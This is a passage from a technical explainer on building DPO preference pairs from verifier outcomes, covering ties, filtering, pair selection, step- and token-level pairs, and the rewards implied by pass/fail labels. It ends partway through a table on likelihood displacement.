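π\*(y₁|x) / π\*(y₂|x) = π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) · ( γ / (1 − γ) )^(1/β)

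For a true tie, γ is 0.5 and the last factor is 1, so the ideal policy keeps the two answers in their original proportion.

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the Bradley-Terry model with two extensions that give ties their own probability. In one, published by Rao and Kupper in 1967, an answer wins with probability σ(d − α), where d is its lead in implicit reward and α is the lead below which a judge might notice no difference. Training on a pair marked as a tie pushes d towards zero. With these losses, the tied pairs no longer hurt performance. Using a verifier doesn't require such a loss, but the loss could teach the model that two correct solutions are equally good, which ordinary DPO can't express.

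Another option is to keep near-ties but give them less force. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) uses a reward model that returns a probability q that one answer beats the other, and both orderings enter the loss, weighted by q and 1 − q:

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest at d = log( q / (1 − q) ). If an answer has a 55% chance of being the better one, its implicit reward should be only 0.2 higher than the other's; at 95%, it should be 2.9 higher. The ordinary DPO loss, by contrast, always falls as the gap grows. A single pass or fail doesn't give this probability, so the method suits graded or noisy metrics better.

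The simplest treatment is to require a minimum margin. Liu and colleagues had their judge score helpfulness from 1 to 10 and kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the worst scored at least two points lower. Requiring a score above 6 prevents the problem of F over H, where a bad answer is chosen because another is worse.

Mislabelled pairs are common enough for such filters to matter. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the reward model preferred the chosen answer in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which consists of code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to spot. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes. Still, when Djuhera and colleagues combined the datasets and filtered out noisy and redundant pairs, the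 resulting dataset was 30% smaller than the best single one, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

### Lengths and duplicates

The model can learn any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers, even one unrelated to success. The most obvious example is length. If a model tends to ramble when it can't solve a problem, its wrong answers will be longer, and DPO may teach it to write shorter answers as well as correct ones. Truncated answers cause the same problem more directly, since they fail only because they reached the length limit.

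Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This limits the length difference within each pair, but chosen answers can still be longer on average. If every chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one, all the pairs would pass the filter and would still teach the model to write more. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers is a useful extra check.

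A model can satisfy some metrics by leaving things out, as with the metric-trained summaries that contained fewer details. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) addresses this problem in summaries of patients' records. It samples several summaries per prompt and discards the prompt if no pair meets a set of constraints. It also checks length when choosing which version of the trained model to keep.

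Duplicates are easier to handle. If the same text were both chosen and rejected, the two halves of the DPO gradient would cancel and the model would learn nothing from the pair. A consistent verifier gives identical texts identical scores, so this happens only if the scoring is noisy, for example because a test sometimes times out. Repeated pairs are a more common problem. On a task with short answers, eight samples may contain only two or three different texts, so without deduplication the model trains on the same contrast repeatedly.

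### Which pairs are worth training on

Several studies have compared ways of selecting pairs. The three largest described here scored answers with reward models or LLM judges, so their findings are indirect evidence about pairs scored by verifiers.

When a reward model does the scoring, developers often sample five answers per prompt and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more answers mostly doesn't improve the trained model, even though the best of 200 answers is usually better than the best of five. They sampled between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As the number of samples grew, the trained models' win rates fluctuated or fell on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which a judge compares two models' answers.

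To find out why, they marked seven positions in each prompt's reward distribution: the lowest, the highest, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations σ on either side of it. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results mostly came from choosing the answer at μ + 2σ and rejecting the one at μ − 2σ. With this pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons after correction for length, about three points more than with the highest- and lowest-reward answers. Pairing answers close in quality worked badly, and μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave only 34.6%.

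The worst of 200 answers is probably so bad that the model learns little from distinguishing it from the best. Xiao and colleagues therefore choose the best of all n answers but reject the worst of only five. They use the worst of five to approximate μ − 2σ, although in a normal distribution it lies on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. With 400 samples, this rule gave a win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for pairing the best of all 400 with the worst. An earlier study had reached 48.2% with the best and worst of only five samples, so most of the gain came from undoing the harm of the extra samples.

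With a pass/fail metric, this problem can't arise in the same form, because all the wrong answers tie for worst and one is picked at random. Extra samples then help by making more prompts usable. With a graded metric, such as the number of tests passed, the finding probably carries over, since the worst of 200 programs may not run at all.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked whether the chosen or the rejected answer matters more. They used a reward model to sort five answers per prompt into quality tiers and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. The table shows their results for about 42,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key.

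| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen answer raised the AlpacaEval score by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by less than three. Because a better chosen answer also widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Better chosen answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap with the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

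Their theory explains why. If the chosen answers come from a distribution π_c and the rejected ones independently from π_r, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · ( π_c(y|x) / π_r(y|x) )^(1/β)

Making the rejected answers worse mostly changes π_r for answers where π_c is already close to zero, so it has little effect on where the policy puts its probability.

These results are compatible with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the choice of rejected answer was crucial, because the worst answer here is the worst of five, as they recommend.

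A verifier already ensures that every chosen answer is right, at least by its own standard, so the finding matters more for graded metrics, where a failing answer can be chosen if it beats another by the minimum margin. On a second, smaller dataset, training on pairs that preferred a low-quality answer to the worst one lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 74.3 to 66.5, which is a reason to drop pairs like F over H. On GSM8K, however, all seven combinations ended within about two points of each other, so the large effect on chat answers may not extend to mathematics.

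*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting pairs before anyone labels them works better than choosing them at random. The selection method picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The tests covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The method had no consistent advantage and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The method did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model, during harmlessness training with one of the reward models. In that case, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 10 points on average, with very large variation between runs, while the selection method kept accuracy steady.

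Selecting pairs before labelling can make more sense if people do the labelling. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate many answers in advance and calculate which comparisons would improve the final policy most. They report better results than common heuristics for the same number of labels. Selection saves much less with a verifier, because eight runs of the tests order all 28 pairs of programs, so a developer can score everything first and select afterwards. Oh's team didn't test code or long reasoning, but the cost their method tries to reduce is small in those settings unless each test run is expensive.

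A scoring rule that is good at picking a single answer can still produce poor training pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares DPO runs whose pairs came from different scoring rules. One rule had been the best at picking a single answer on validation data. The researchers predicted in advance that training on its pairs would come within 0.04 of the result for their main rule, but it did not. A pair also depends on which answer the rule ranks last, which doesn't matter when picking a single answer.

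### Pairs in released models

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives an early industrial example of pairing passing answers with failing ones. The company sampled answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding, then checked them by running code and matching known answers. It used answers that passed as the chosen examples and those that failed as the rejected ones. The process, which also included some human review, produced about 150,000 pairs.

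*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a similar procedure with 32 answers per problem. The procedure ranks the answers by correctness and tool use, and produces about 50,000 pairs. With 32 samples, even a problem that the model solves 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of yielding at least one right and one wrong answer.

Other developers train models on measured outcomes for some prompts and on predicted preferences for others. *Skill Weaving* (2026) compares final answers in mathematics with the known solution, runs programs in a sandbox and checks whether a database query returns the right result. For open-ended requests, it uses two reward models.

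*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) uses DPO only for writing, following instructions and safety. Its more than 100,000 pairs come from a reward model, manual annotation and refusals that the model generated. Liu and colleagues built 154,561 pairs for their smaller model and included mathematics and code. The LLM judge scored those too, although a program could have checked the mathematics responses against the final answers that came with the problems.

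## Pairs finer than a whole answer

A verifier gives one verdict on an answer that may run to hundreds of tokens, and DPO applies that verdict to all of them. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, a training step on a pair pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen answer and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one. If the two answers begin with the same tokens, the step doesn't push on those tokens because their terms cancel.

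In the answer to the prime-number problem that ended in 75, the model listed 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, left out 2, and then added the seven numbers correctly. Training on this pair lowers the probability of the correct addition along with that of the faulty list. Similarly, if a successful answer includes a wrong step that the model recovered from, training raises the probability of that step. Working out which parts of an answer made it succeed or fail is called *credit assignment*.

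Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tested how much harm lucky steps can do. They inserted steps from which their model usually went wrong into mathematics solutions with correct final answers. The final answers stayed correct, so an answer key would have accepted every solution. A model trained to imitate these solutions did worse than the model that had produced the inserted steps.

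### Finding the step that went wrong

Identifying which steps hurt an answer requires knowing how each step changed the chance of success. A researcher can estimate this with only an answer key by cutting the answer off after a step, letting the model finish it several times, and counting the correct continuations. If 60% of continuations succeed from just before a step and 10% from just after it, the step has an *advantage* of −0.5.

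Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used a simple version of this idea in *SELF-EXPLORE*. They sampled four continuations after each step of a failed solution and looked for the first step from which all four failed, which they call the "first pit". The question and the steps before the pit became a new prompt. The pit alone became the rejected answer, and a successful continuation of the new prompt became the chosen one. The good early steps are part of the prompt, so the DPO loss doesn't apply to them, and the failed solution's steps after the pit are left out of the pair.

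They also tried two variants. The table shows the percentage of problems that DeepSeek-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved after DPO on each kind of pair:

| Chosen / rejected | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole right answer / whole wrong answer | 74.8 | 34.9 |
| Full continuation / first pit only | 78.5 | 37.7 |
| Full continuation / first pit and everything after it | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| One good step / first pit only | 75.7 | 35.8 |

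The second and third rows differ only in whether DPO also lowers the probability of the steps after the first error. Doing so lowered scores by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH, a set of competition problems. This is fairly direct evidence that the credit problem matters, since the later steps are often sound reasoning from a wrong number, like the addition that gave 75.

Setlur and colleagues found a larger difference. DPO on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions didn't improve on imitation, even after they tuned β. When they cut each wrong solution off after its worst step, DPO matched what imitation would have achieved with about eight times as many training problems. They also proved that DPO on suitably sampled pairs of single steps has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage.

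Whole-answer pairs don't always fail this badly. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, they improved accuracy on mathematics problems even without resampling.

### Pivotal tokens

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, went down to single tokens. Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and part of its training data came from a procedure called *pivotal token search*. It works as follows:

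1. Keep only questions that the model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones.
2. Take one complete answer and estimate the chance of success at its start and its end.
3. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, split the answer in two and estimate the chance at the dividing point.
4. Treat each half the same way, and stop when the change across a segment is below the threshold or only one token is left.
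5. If the chance still jumps across a single token, that token is pivotal.
6. Use the question and the text before the pivotal token as the prompt. Choose a next token that raises the chance of success and reject one that lowers it.

Splitting the answer this way takes far fewer estimates than checking every token. If only one token in a 512-token answer matters, nine splits isolate it, so about ten positions need estimates instead of more than 500. However, the search can overlook tokens whose effects cancel. If one token raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 and a later one lowers it back to 0.4, the segment containing both shows no net change.

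Both answers in the resulting pair are one token long, so the DPO loss compares only two candidates for the next token. The rejected token need not be wrong. In one of the report's examples, the model can solve an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn or by cross-multiplying directly. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often when it cross-multiplies.

Abdin and colleagues show why whole-answer DPO would handle such tokens badly. GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving a certain MATH problem. They re-estimated this chance after every token of one correct solution, using 529 continuations each time. The word "negative" made success much more likely. Shortly afterwards the model wrote "(a", although at that point it would have written "(b" 88% of the time, and the chance fell sharply.

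This solution happened to recover, so whole-answer DPO would treat it as a chosen answer and push up "(a" with the rest. The push would be strong, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score in the network's output layer is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. For "(a", with a probability of 12%, that is 0.88, compared with 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90%.

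Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO. The first used about 250,000 examples, nearly all of them multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The second used about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, which GPT-4o had judged for accuracy, style and detail. Abdin and colleagues also trained a version that skipped the first round:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Token pairs only | Judged pairs only | Both |
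|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat requests scored by a GPT-4 judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

The token pairs helped more on the two reasoning tests, clearly on MATH but by only 1.2 points on GPQA. The judged pairs helped more on ArenaHard, but GPT-4 models both labelled those pairs and scored that benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4 models rate highly. On DROP, a reading test with known answers, the token pairs raised the score from 82.8 to 86.1 and the judged pairs lowered it to 71.8, although Abdin and colleagues think the standard scoring script misrepresents the model's performance.

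The ablation doesn't show that single tokens make better pairs than whole answers, because the two rounds also differ in their labels, prompts and size, and no run used whole answers ranked by the same answer keys. Hwang and colleagues' comparison is cleaner. In it, choosing one good step worked less well than choosing a full continuation, which gives some reason to doubt that the shortest pairs are best.

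### Testing each function of a program

Parts of a code answer can be tested separately, since a function can run on its own. But a function that fails its tests doesn't come with a better version to pair it with. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* therefore bases its method, Step-KTODER, on KTO, which needs no pairs.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named their method after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r be an answer's implicit reward without the factor β. With the default weights, the loss for one answer is

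good answer: 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) )

bad answer: 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) )

Here z₀ is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KTO compares each answer with z₀, whereas DPO compares it with the other answer in its pair. If the policy raises r for good answers through crude changes that also move it far from the reference model, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Answers whose r is very far from z₀ have almost no influence on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but good answers that are hard to learn can lose their influence too.

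On the same UltraFeedback data, one model solved 40.0% of GSM8K problems after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. The model still solved 50.0% when KTO received only one answer from each pair. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers, and KTO still beat DPO.

Step-KTODER applies the KTO loss to whole programs and to the functions inside them. Its data takes four steps to build:

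1. A strong code model rewrites a known solution as several functions. The rewrite stays only if it passes the original tests.
2. The same model writes test inputs for each function, and running the known solution supplies the expected outputs.
3. The model in training receives the program with its function bodies removed and fills them in eight times.
4. The original tests judge each complete program. Each function also goes into the known solution in place of its counterpart, where its own tests judge it.

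The researchers checked the generated tests by planting errors in working functions, such as a reversed comparison or a changed constant. The tests caught 92.6% of about 28,000 such errors. About 17% of the testable functions had no valid test, and the method uses no function label for them.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the two hardest benchmarks:

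| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| DPO on whole programs | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| KTO on whole programs | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Step-KTODER | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Step-KTODER without conflicting labels | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Function labels only | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Step-KTODER with an LLM judge's function labels | 9.5 | 11.2 |

The gains are small. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the lead over KTO is only two more solved problems, and one for each of the other two models in the main comparison. On LiveCodeBench, the smallest model did no better with Step-KTODER than with DPO. However, Step-KTODER beat KTO on both benchmarks in all three training runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, which used different random seeds. There was almost no difference on five easier benchmarks.

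The "conflicting labels" in the table are cases where the program and function labels disagree. For each of the three models, the training set contained between 1,194 and 1,428 programs that passed the original tests even though at least one of their functions failed its own tests. For example, one task-scheduling program computed the minimum number of time slots without ensuring that it was at least the number of tasks, and the original tests didn't catch the error. Most of Step-KTODER's advantage disappeared without the conflicting cases, which makes sense because a function label adds the most information when it contradicts the program's label.

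Disagreement can also mean that the function's tests are bad. In a problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only surviving test for one function used an empty list, so a wrong function passed. This is one reason to keep the verdict on the whole program, and training on function labels alone gave worse results.

The functions labeled as failing usually contain the real fault. The researchers took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing ones with correct versions. That repaired 74.9% of the programs, compared with 32.9% for replacing the same number of functions at random and 1.2% for replacing functions that had passed.

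### Running the code or asking a judge

Writing and running tests for every function is laborious, so the researchers tried using a language model to label the functions instead. They gave GPT-5.4 mini each function's code and tests and asked whether the function would pass. The model recognised 94.1% of the failing functions but accepted only 52.2% of the working ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines the same tendency to reject correct code, under the name "overcorrection".

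In the training set, about 2.5 functions passed for every one that failed. If the judge makes errors at the same rates there, more than half of the functions it marks as failing actually work. The model trained on its labels scored 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, worse than KTO without any function labels and slightly worse than no further training. The judge's overall agreement with the tests, 73.2%, doesn't show this problem because it averages a very good rate with one close to guessing.

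### What finer labels cost

Step-KTODER's data for the 3-billion-parameter model took about 78 GPU-hours, of which 43 went into generating tests. The rewritten solutions and the tests can be reused for other models, so each new model adds only about 11 hours of sampling. The method works only on problems that split naturally into functions, which excludes many of the hardest ones.

Estimating the chance of success after every step can take far more compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) gives a figure of 23,040 GPU-hours for sampling eight continuations from each of about a million steps. The resulting labels were for training a *process reward model*, a network that scores single steps, but labels for DPO pairs would need the same sampling.

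The estimates are also noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the sampling could give a different count of successes. With eight continuations before a token and eight after it, and a true chance of success near 50%, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.25. That is larger than the jump of 0.2 that Abdin and colleagues highlight in their example. Hwang and colleagues' rule is also vulnerable to noise. If the model succeeds 20% of the time from a step, there is a 41% chance that all four continuations fail and the step is mistaken for a pit. Yet they saw no improvement from using up to 32 continuations instead of four, so discouraging steps that merely make success unlikely may do little harm.

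More samples don't remove every labeling error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations. A weak model may fail to finish a solution from a correct step, while a model that notices and corrects its mistakes can succeed from a wrong one. *Beyond the First Error* warns that success from wrong steps becomes a bigger problem as models learn to check their own work.

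How much this dependence on the model matters varies with the purpose. A process reward model should detect wrong steps regardless of who wrote them. Pivotal token search measures which choice works better for one particular model, so the dependence is intended, but the labels go out of date as training changes that model.

### When one label for the whole answer is enough

Finer labels add nothing when an answer contains only one real decision. Step-KTODER uses function labels only when a program has at least two labelled functions, because a single function's label mostly repeats the label for the whole program.

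Whole-answer labels can work for longer answers if enough answers are labelled. Suppose there are eight answers to the prime-number problem. Five start their list with 2, and four of those are right. The other three start with 3, and all are wrong. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives 16 pairs. In 12 of them the chosen list starts with 2 and the rejected one with 3. In the other four both lists start with 2, so the shared start cancels. The pairs therefore favour starting with 2, although nobody labelled that step. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) demonstrates this kind of averaging for GRPO and finds that sampled answers share openings very often in practice.

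DPO may also learn some of this by generalising across prompts. *From r to Q* (2024) trained a model with DPO on whole answers, then computed the implicit reward of each token in a summary edited to include false details about a job and its salary. The false details stood out, but this was an illustration rather than a measurement over many texts. *TokenRatio* (2026) changes the loss to model preferences between tokens explicitly, but still uses only comparisons of whole answers.

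Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. The proof assumes that the data cover the relevant situations well, and a polynomial factor can still be large. For example, a quadratic factor is 400 for 20 steps. But *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that for tasks that succeed only if every step does, the number of examples needed can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps, which is about a million for 20 steps.

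Long agent runs come closest to that case, and they also contain the most good work when they fail. For an agent that operates web pages, *What Broke & Why* recommends pairing a good and a bad action taken in the same state of the page. It reports that pairing whole runs instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure it takes from earlier work on a method called TGPO.

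## What the DPO loss learns from outcome labels

The DPO loss treats each pair's label as a noisy comparison between two rewards, whether the pair contains whole answers, steps or single tokens. When people do the ranking, the reward represents how much they like an answer. A verifier only checks whether an answer passes or fails, so one has to work out which reward its labels imply.

### The reward behind a pass or a fail

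Suppose an answer y succeeds with probability s(y). The probability can lie between 0 and 1 if the tests use random inputs, for example, or if a second system that samples its output determines the result. Take two answers y and y′ with success probabilities s and s′, score them independently, and keep the pair only if exactly one succeeds. (Two forecasts of the same election break the independence assumption, because one event settles both.)

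The first answer passes and the second fails with probability s(1 − s′). The reverse happens with probability s′(1 − s). Among the pairs that survive, y therefore wins with probability

P(y beats y′) = s(1 − s′) / ( s(1 − s′) + s′(1 − s) )

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − s)(1 − s′) turns each probability into odds, s/(1 − s). With o and o′ for the two odds,

P(y beats y′) = o / (o + o′) = σ( log o − log o′ )

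This is the Bradley-Terry model with the log-odds of success, logit s = log(s/(1 − s)), as the reward. It holds exactly, without any assumption about human psychology.

Statisticians knew this result long before DPO. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many derivations of the model, and two of them match this case. One compares two candidates on a test that exactly one of them passes. In the other, two teams play a sudden-death shoot-out, repeating tied rounds until one scores and the other misses. The tied rounds correspond to the tied pairs that a developer drops, and each team's strength is its odds of scoring.

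Pairing a random passing answer with a random failing one leads to the same reward. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if the chosen answers come from a distribution p₊ and the rejected ones independently from p₋, then Bradley-Terry holds exactly with reward log(p₊/p₋). *RLVF* (2024) proved this earlier for answers from a "good" and a "bad" policy. With a verifier, p₊(y) is proportional to μ(y)·s(y) and p₋(y) to μ(y)·(1 − s(y)), where μ is the distribution that produced the samples. μ cancels in the ratio, leaving logit s(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore doesn't depend on how often the model writes an answer. Filtering pairs by length difference doesn't change the reward either, as long as the filter ignores which answer won.

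### Two different targets

The optimal policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Putting in the log-odds gives the target of DPO on outcome labels. Reinforcement learning on the verifier's score has a different target, because the average score of an answer is simply s:

DPO: π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( s(y) / (1 − s(y)) )^(1/β)

Reinforcement learning: π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( s(y)/β )

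Suppose a model can solve an equation by method A, which succeeds 90% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 60% of the time. The model starts out choosing each method half the time, and training can change only this choice.

| Training | Weight of A | Weight of B | A's advantage | How often the optimal policy chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 2.46 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 57% |
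| DPO, β = 0.1 | 9¹⁰ | 1.5¹⁰ | about 60 million | almost always |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | e⁹ | e⁶ | 20 | 95% |

DPO and reinforcement learning both favour A, and with a small enough β both would choose it nearly every time. They differ in how far they depart from the reference model to favour it. Raising β for DPO or lowering it for reinforcement learning could give A the same advantage in both. With three or more methods to choose from, though, adjusting β generally can't match all the ratios, because log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1. An improvement from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while one from 50% to 60% raises them by only half. In reinforcement learning, the second improvement counts ten times as much as the first.

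DPO on outcome labels has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the log-odds of success as the reward. RLVR has a different optimum because it trains on the success rate itself. RLVR's objective is the better fit for a developer who wants as many right answers as possible for a given distance from the reference model.

### When the verdict never varies

In the most common use of a verifier, a given answer either always passes or always fails. For the prime-number problem, a finished answer that ends in 77 always passes, and one that ends in 75 always fails. Then s is 1 or 0, and its log-odds are plus or minus infinity. The loss for the pair is −log σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The loss approaches zero as d grows but never reaches it, so no finite d minimizes it.

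Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general rule that the average loss is lowest when the lead equals the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if one answer always beats another, the infinite lead makes the loser's optimal probability zero for every value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains the policy.

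Reinforcement learning on the same verdicts has a finite target. With β = 1, as calculated earlier, it raises a model's success rate on a problem from 20% to about 40%. DPO would push the rate towards 100% whether β is 1 or 10, as long as the pairs cover all the answers. DPO also doesn't determine how the policy should divide its probability among the right answers, because no pair compares two of them.

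β still affects how training proceeds. A pair's weight in the gradient falls to about 0.05 once the lead in implicit reward reaches 3. With β = 1 that takes a change of 3 in the gap between the two log-probabilities, and with β = 0.1 it takes a change of 30. Together with the learning rate and the number of steps, β thus influences where the policy is when training stops. Choosing that moment, usually by checking accuracy on held-out problems, becomes part of the method.

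Human labels can cause the same problem in practice, because most datasets contain a single judgement of each pair. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and the preference will then look certain in the data. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this case from true certainty. With more labellers, the measured preference would approach 80%, but rerunning a deterministic verifier gives the same result every time.

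A real network has some protection because it can't adjust every text independently. If it has learned to tell answers apart only by their method, it sees both right and wrong answers from method A, and the loss is lowest at the finite log-odds of each method's success rate. Fixed labels on single texts can therefore teach a sensible preference between methods. The protection weakens if the network trains on the same pairs long enough to memorise them.

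### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. They define a family of objectives that reward an answer according to some increasing function Ψ of its chance of beating a rival, minus the usual KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds function and Bradley-Terry holds, the objective has the same optimum as DPO and RLHF. If Ψ leaves the probability as it is, the reward can't exceed 1. The authors call the resulting method identity preference optimisation (IPO), and its loss for one pair is

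loss = ( log( π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-ratios widens, while IPO sets a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the gap. In the worked example with the prime numbers, β was 0.1, so the target is 5. The right answer's log-probability had risen by 3 and the wrong one's had fallen by 5, which made the gap 8. IPO would shrink that gap toward 5, while DPO would keep widening it.

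For fixed verdicts, the IPO loss is zero on every pair if the probability of each right answer relative to each wrong one has grown by a factor of e^(1/(2β)). Reinforcement learning on a score of 1 or 0 increases this ratio by a factor of e^(1/β). IPO with β = 0.5 therefore has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with β = 1, if the pairs cover all the answers. Both would take the model from 20% correct to about 40%.

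Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems. In one, the data consisted of three comparisons, in which answer a beat b, a beat c, and b beat c. DPO ended up always choosing a at every β they tried, whereas IPO stayed closer to the starting policy when β was larger. They trained no language models, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show that IPO produces better language models. Stopping DPO training early may also keep the model close to the starting policy.

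The paper also suggests why RLHF suffers less than DPO from labels that are certain. RLHF's reward model would need infinite rewards to fit these labels perfectly, but developers regularise the model, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

### What ranking leaves out

Ranking also discards the size of a score difference, as in the example of the eight programs. Human comparisons preserve some of this information because people disagree more often when two answers are close in quality. They might prefer the better of two similar summaries 55% of the time and the better of two very different ones 95% of the time. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model fits a small reward gap to the first pair and a large one to the second. A deterministic metric ranks both pairs the same way every time, so the frequencies contain no information about the size of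 the difference.

In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) study the related problem of pairs without a clear winner. They found that about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback had equal scores. They first train a reward model, then train the policy to reproduce the differences between the reward model's rewards while also learning from the preference labels. In their experiments on UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries, the resulting models earned higher rewards than models trained with DPO and, on average, handled noisy labels better.

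With an outcome metric, a developer can skip the reward model because the scores already exist. For a score m, the optimal policy for reinforcement learning satisfies

β log( π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π\*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ) = m(y) − m(y′)

Training can therefore minimise the squared difference between the two sides. If m is the share of tests passed, a pair whose responses pass 10 and 0 of 10 tests gets a target of 1, and a pair whose responses pass 7 and 4 gets a target of 0.3. This helps only if the size of the difference is meaningful. Passing the tenth test might matter far more than passing the third, and in that case it is safer to rely on which response scored higher than on by how much.

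### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

A finite target for the gap between the chosen and rejected answers still doesn't determine the probability of either one. Under both DPO and IPO, the chosen answer can lose probability while its lead over the rejected one grows, which is called likelihood displacement. Whether this matters depends on which other answers gain the lost probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in a very simple setting in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Their prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement, and the chosen and rejected answers were single, different tokens. After a short round of imitation training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. For each of three cases, the table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

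| Model | Chosen / rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
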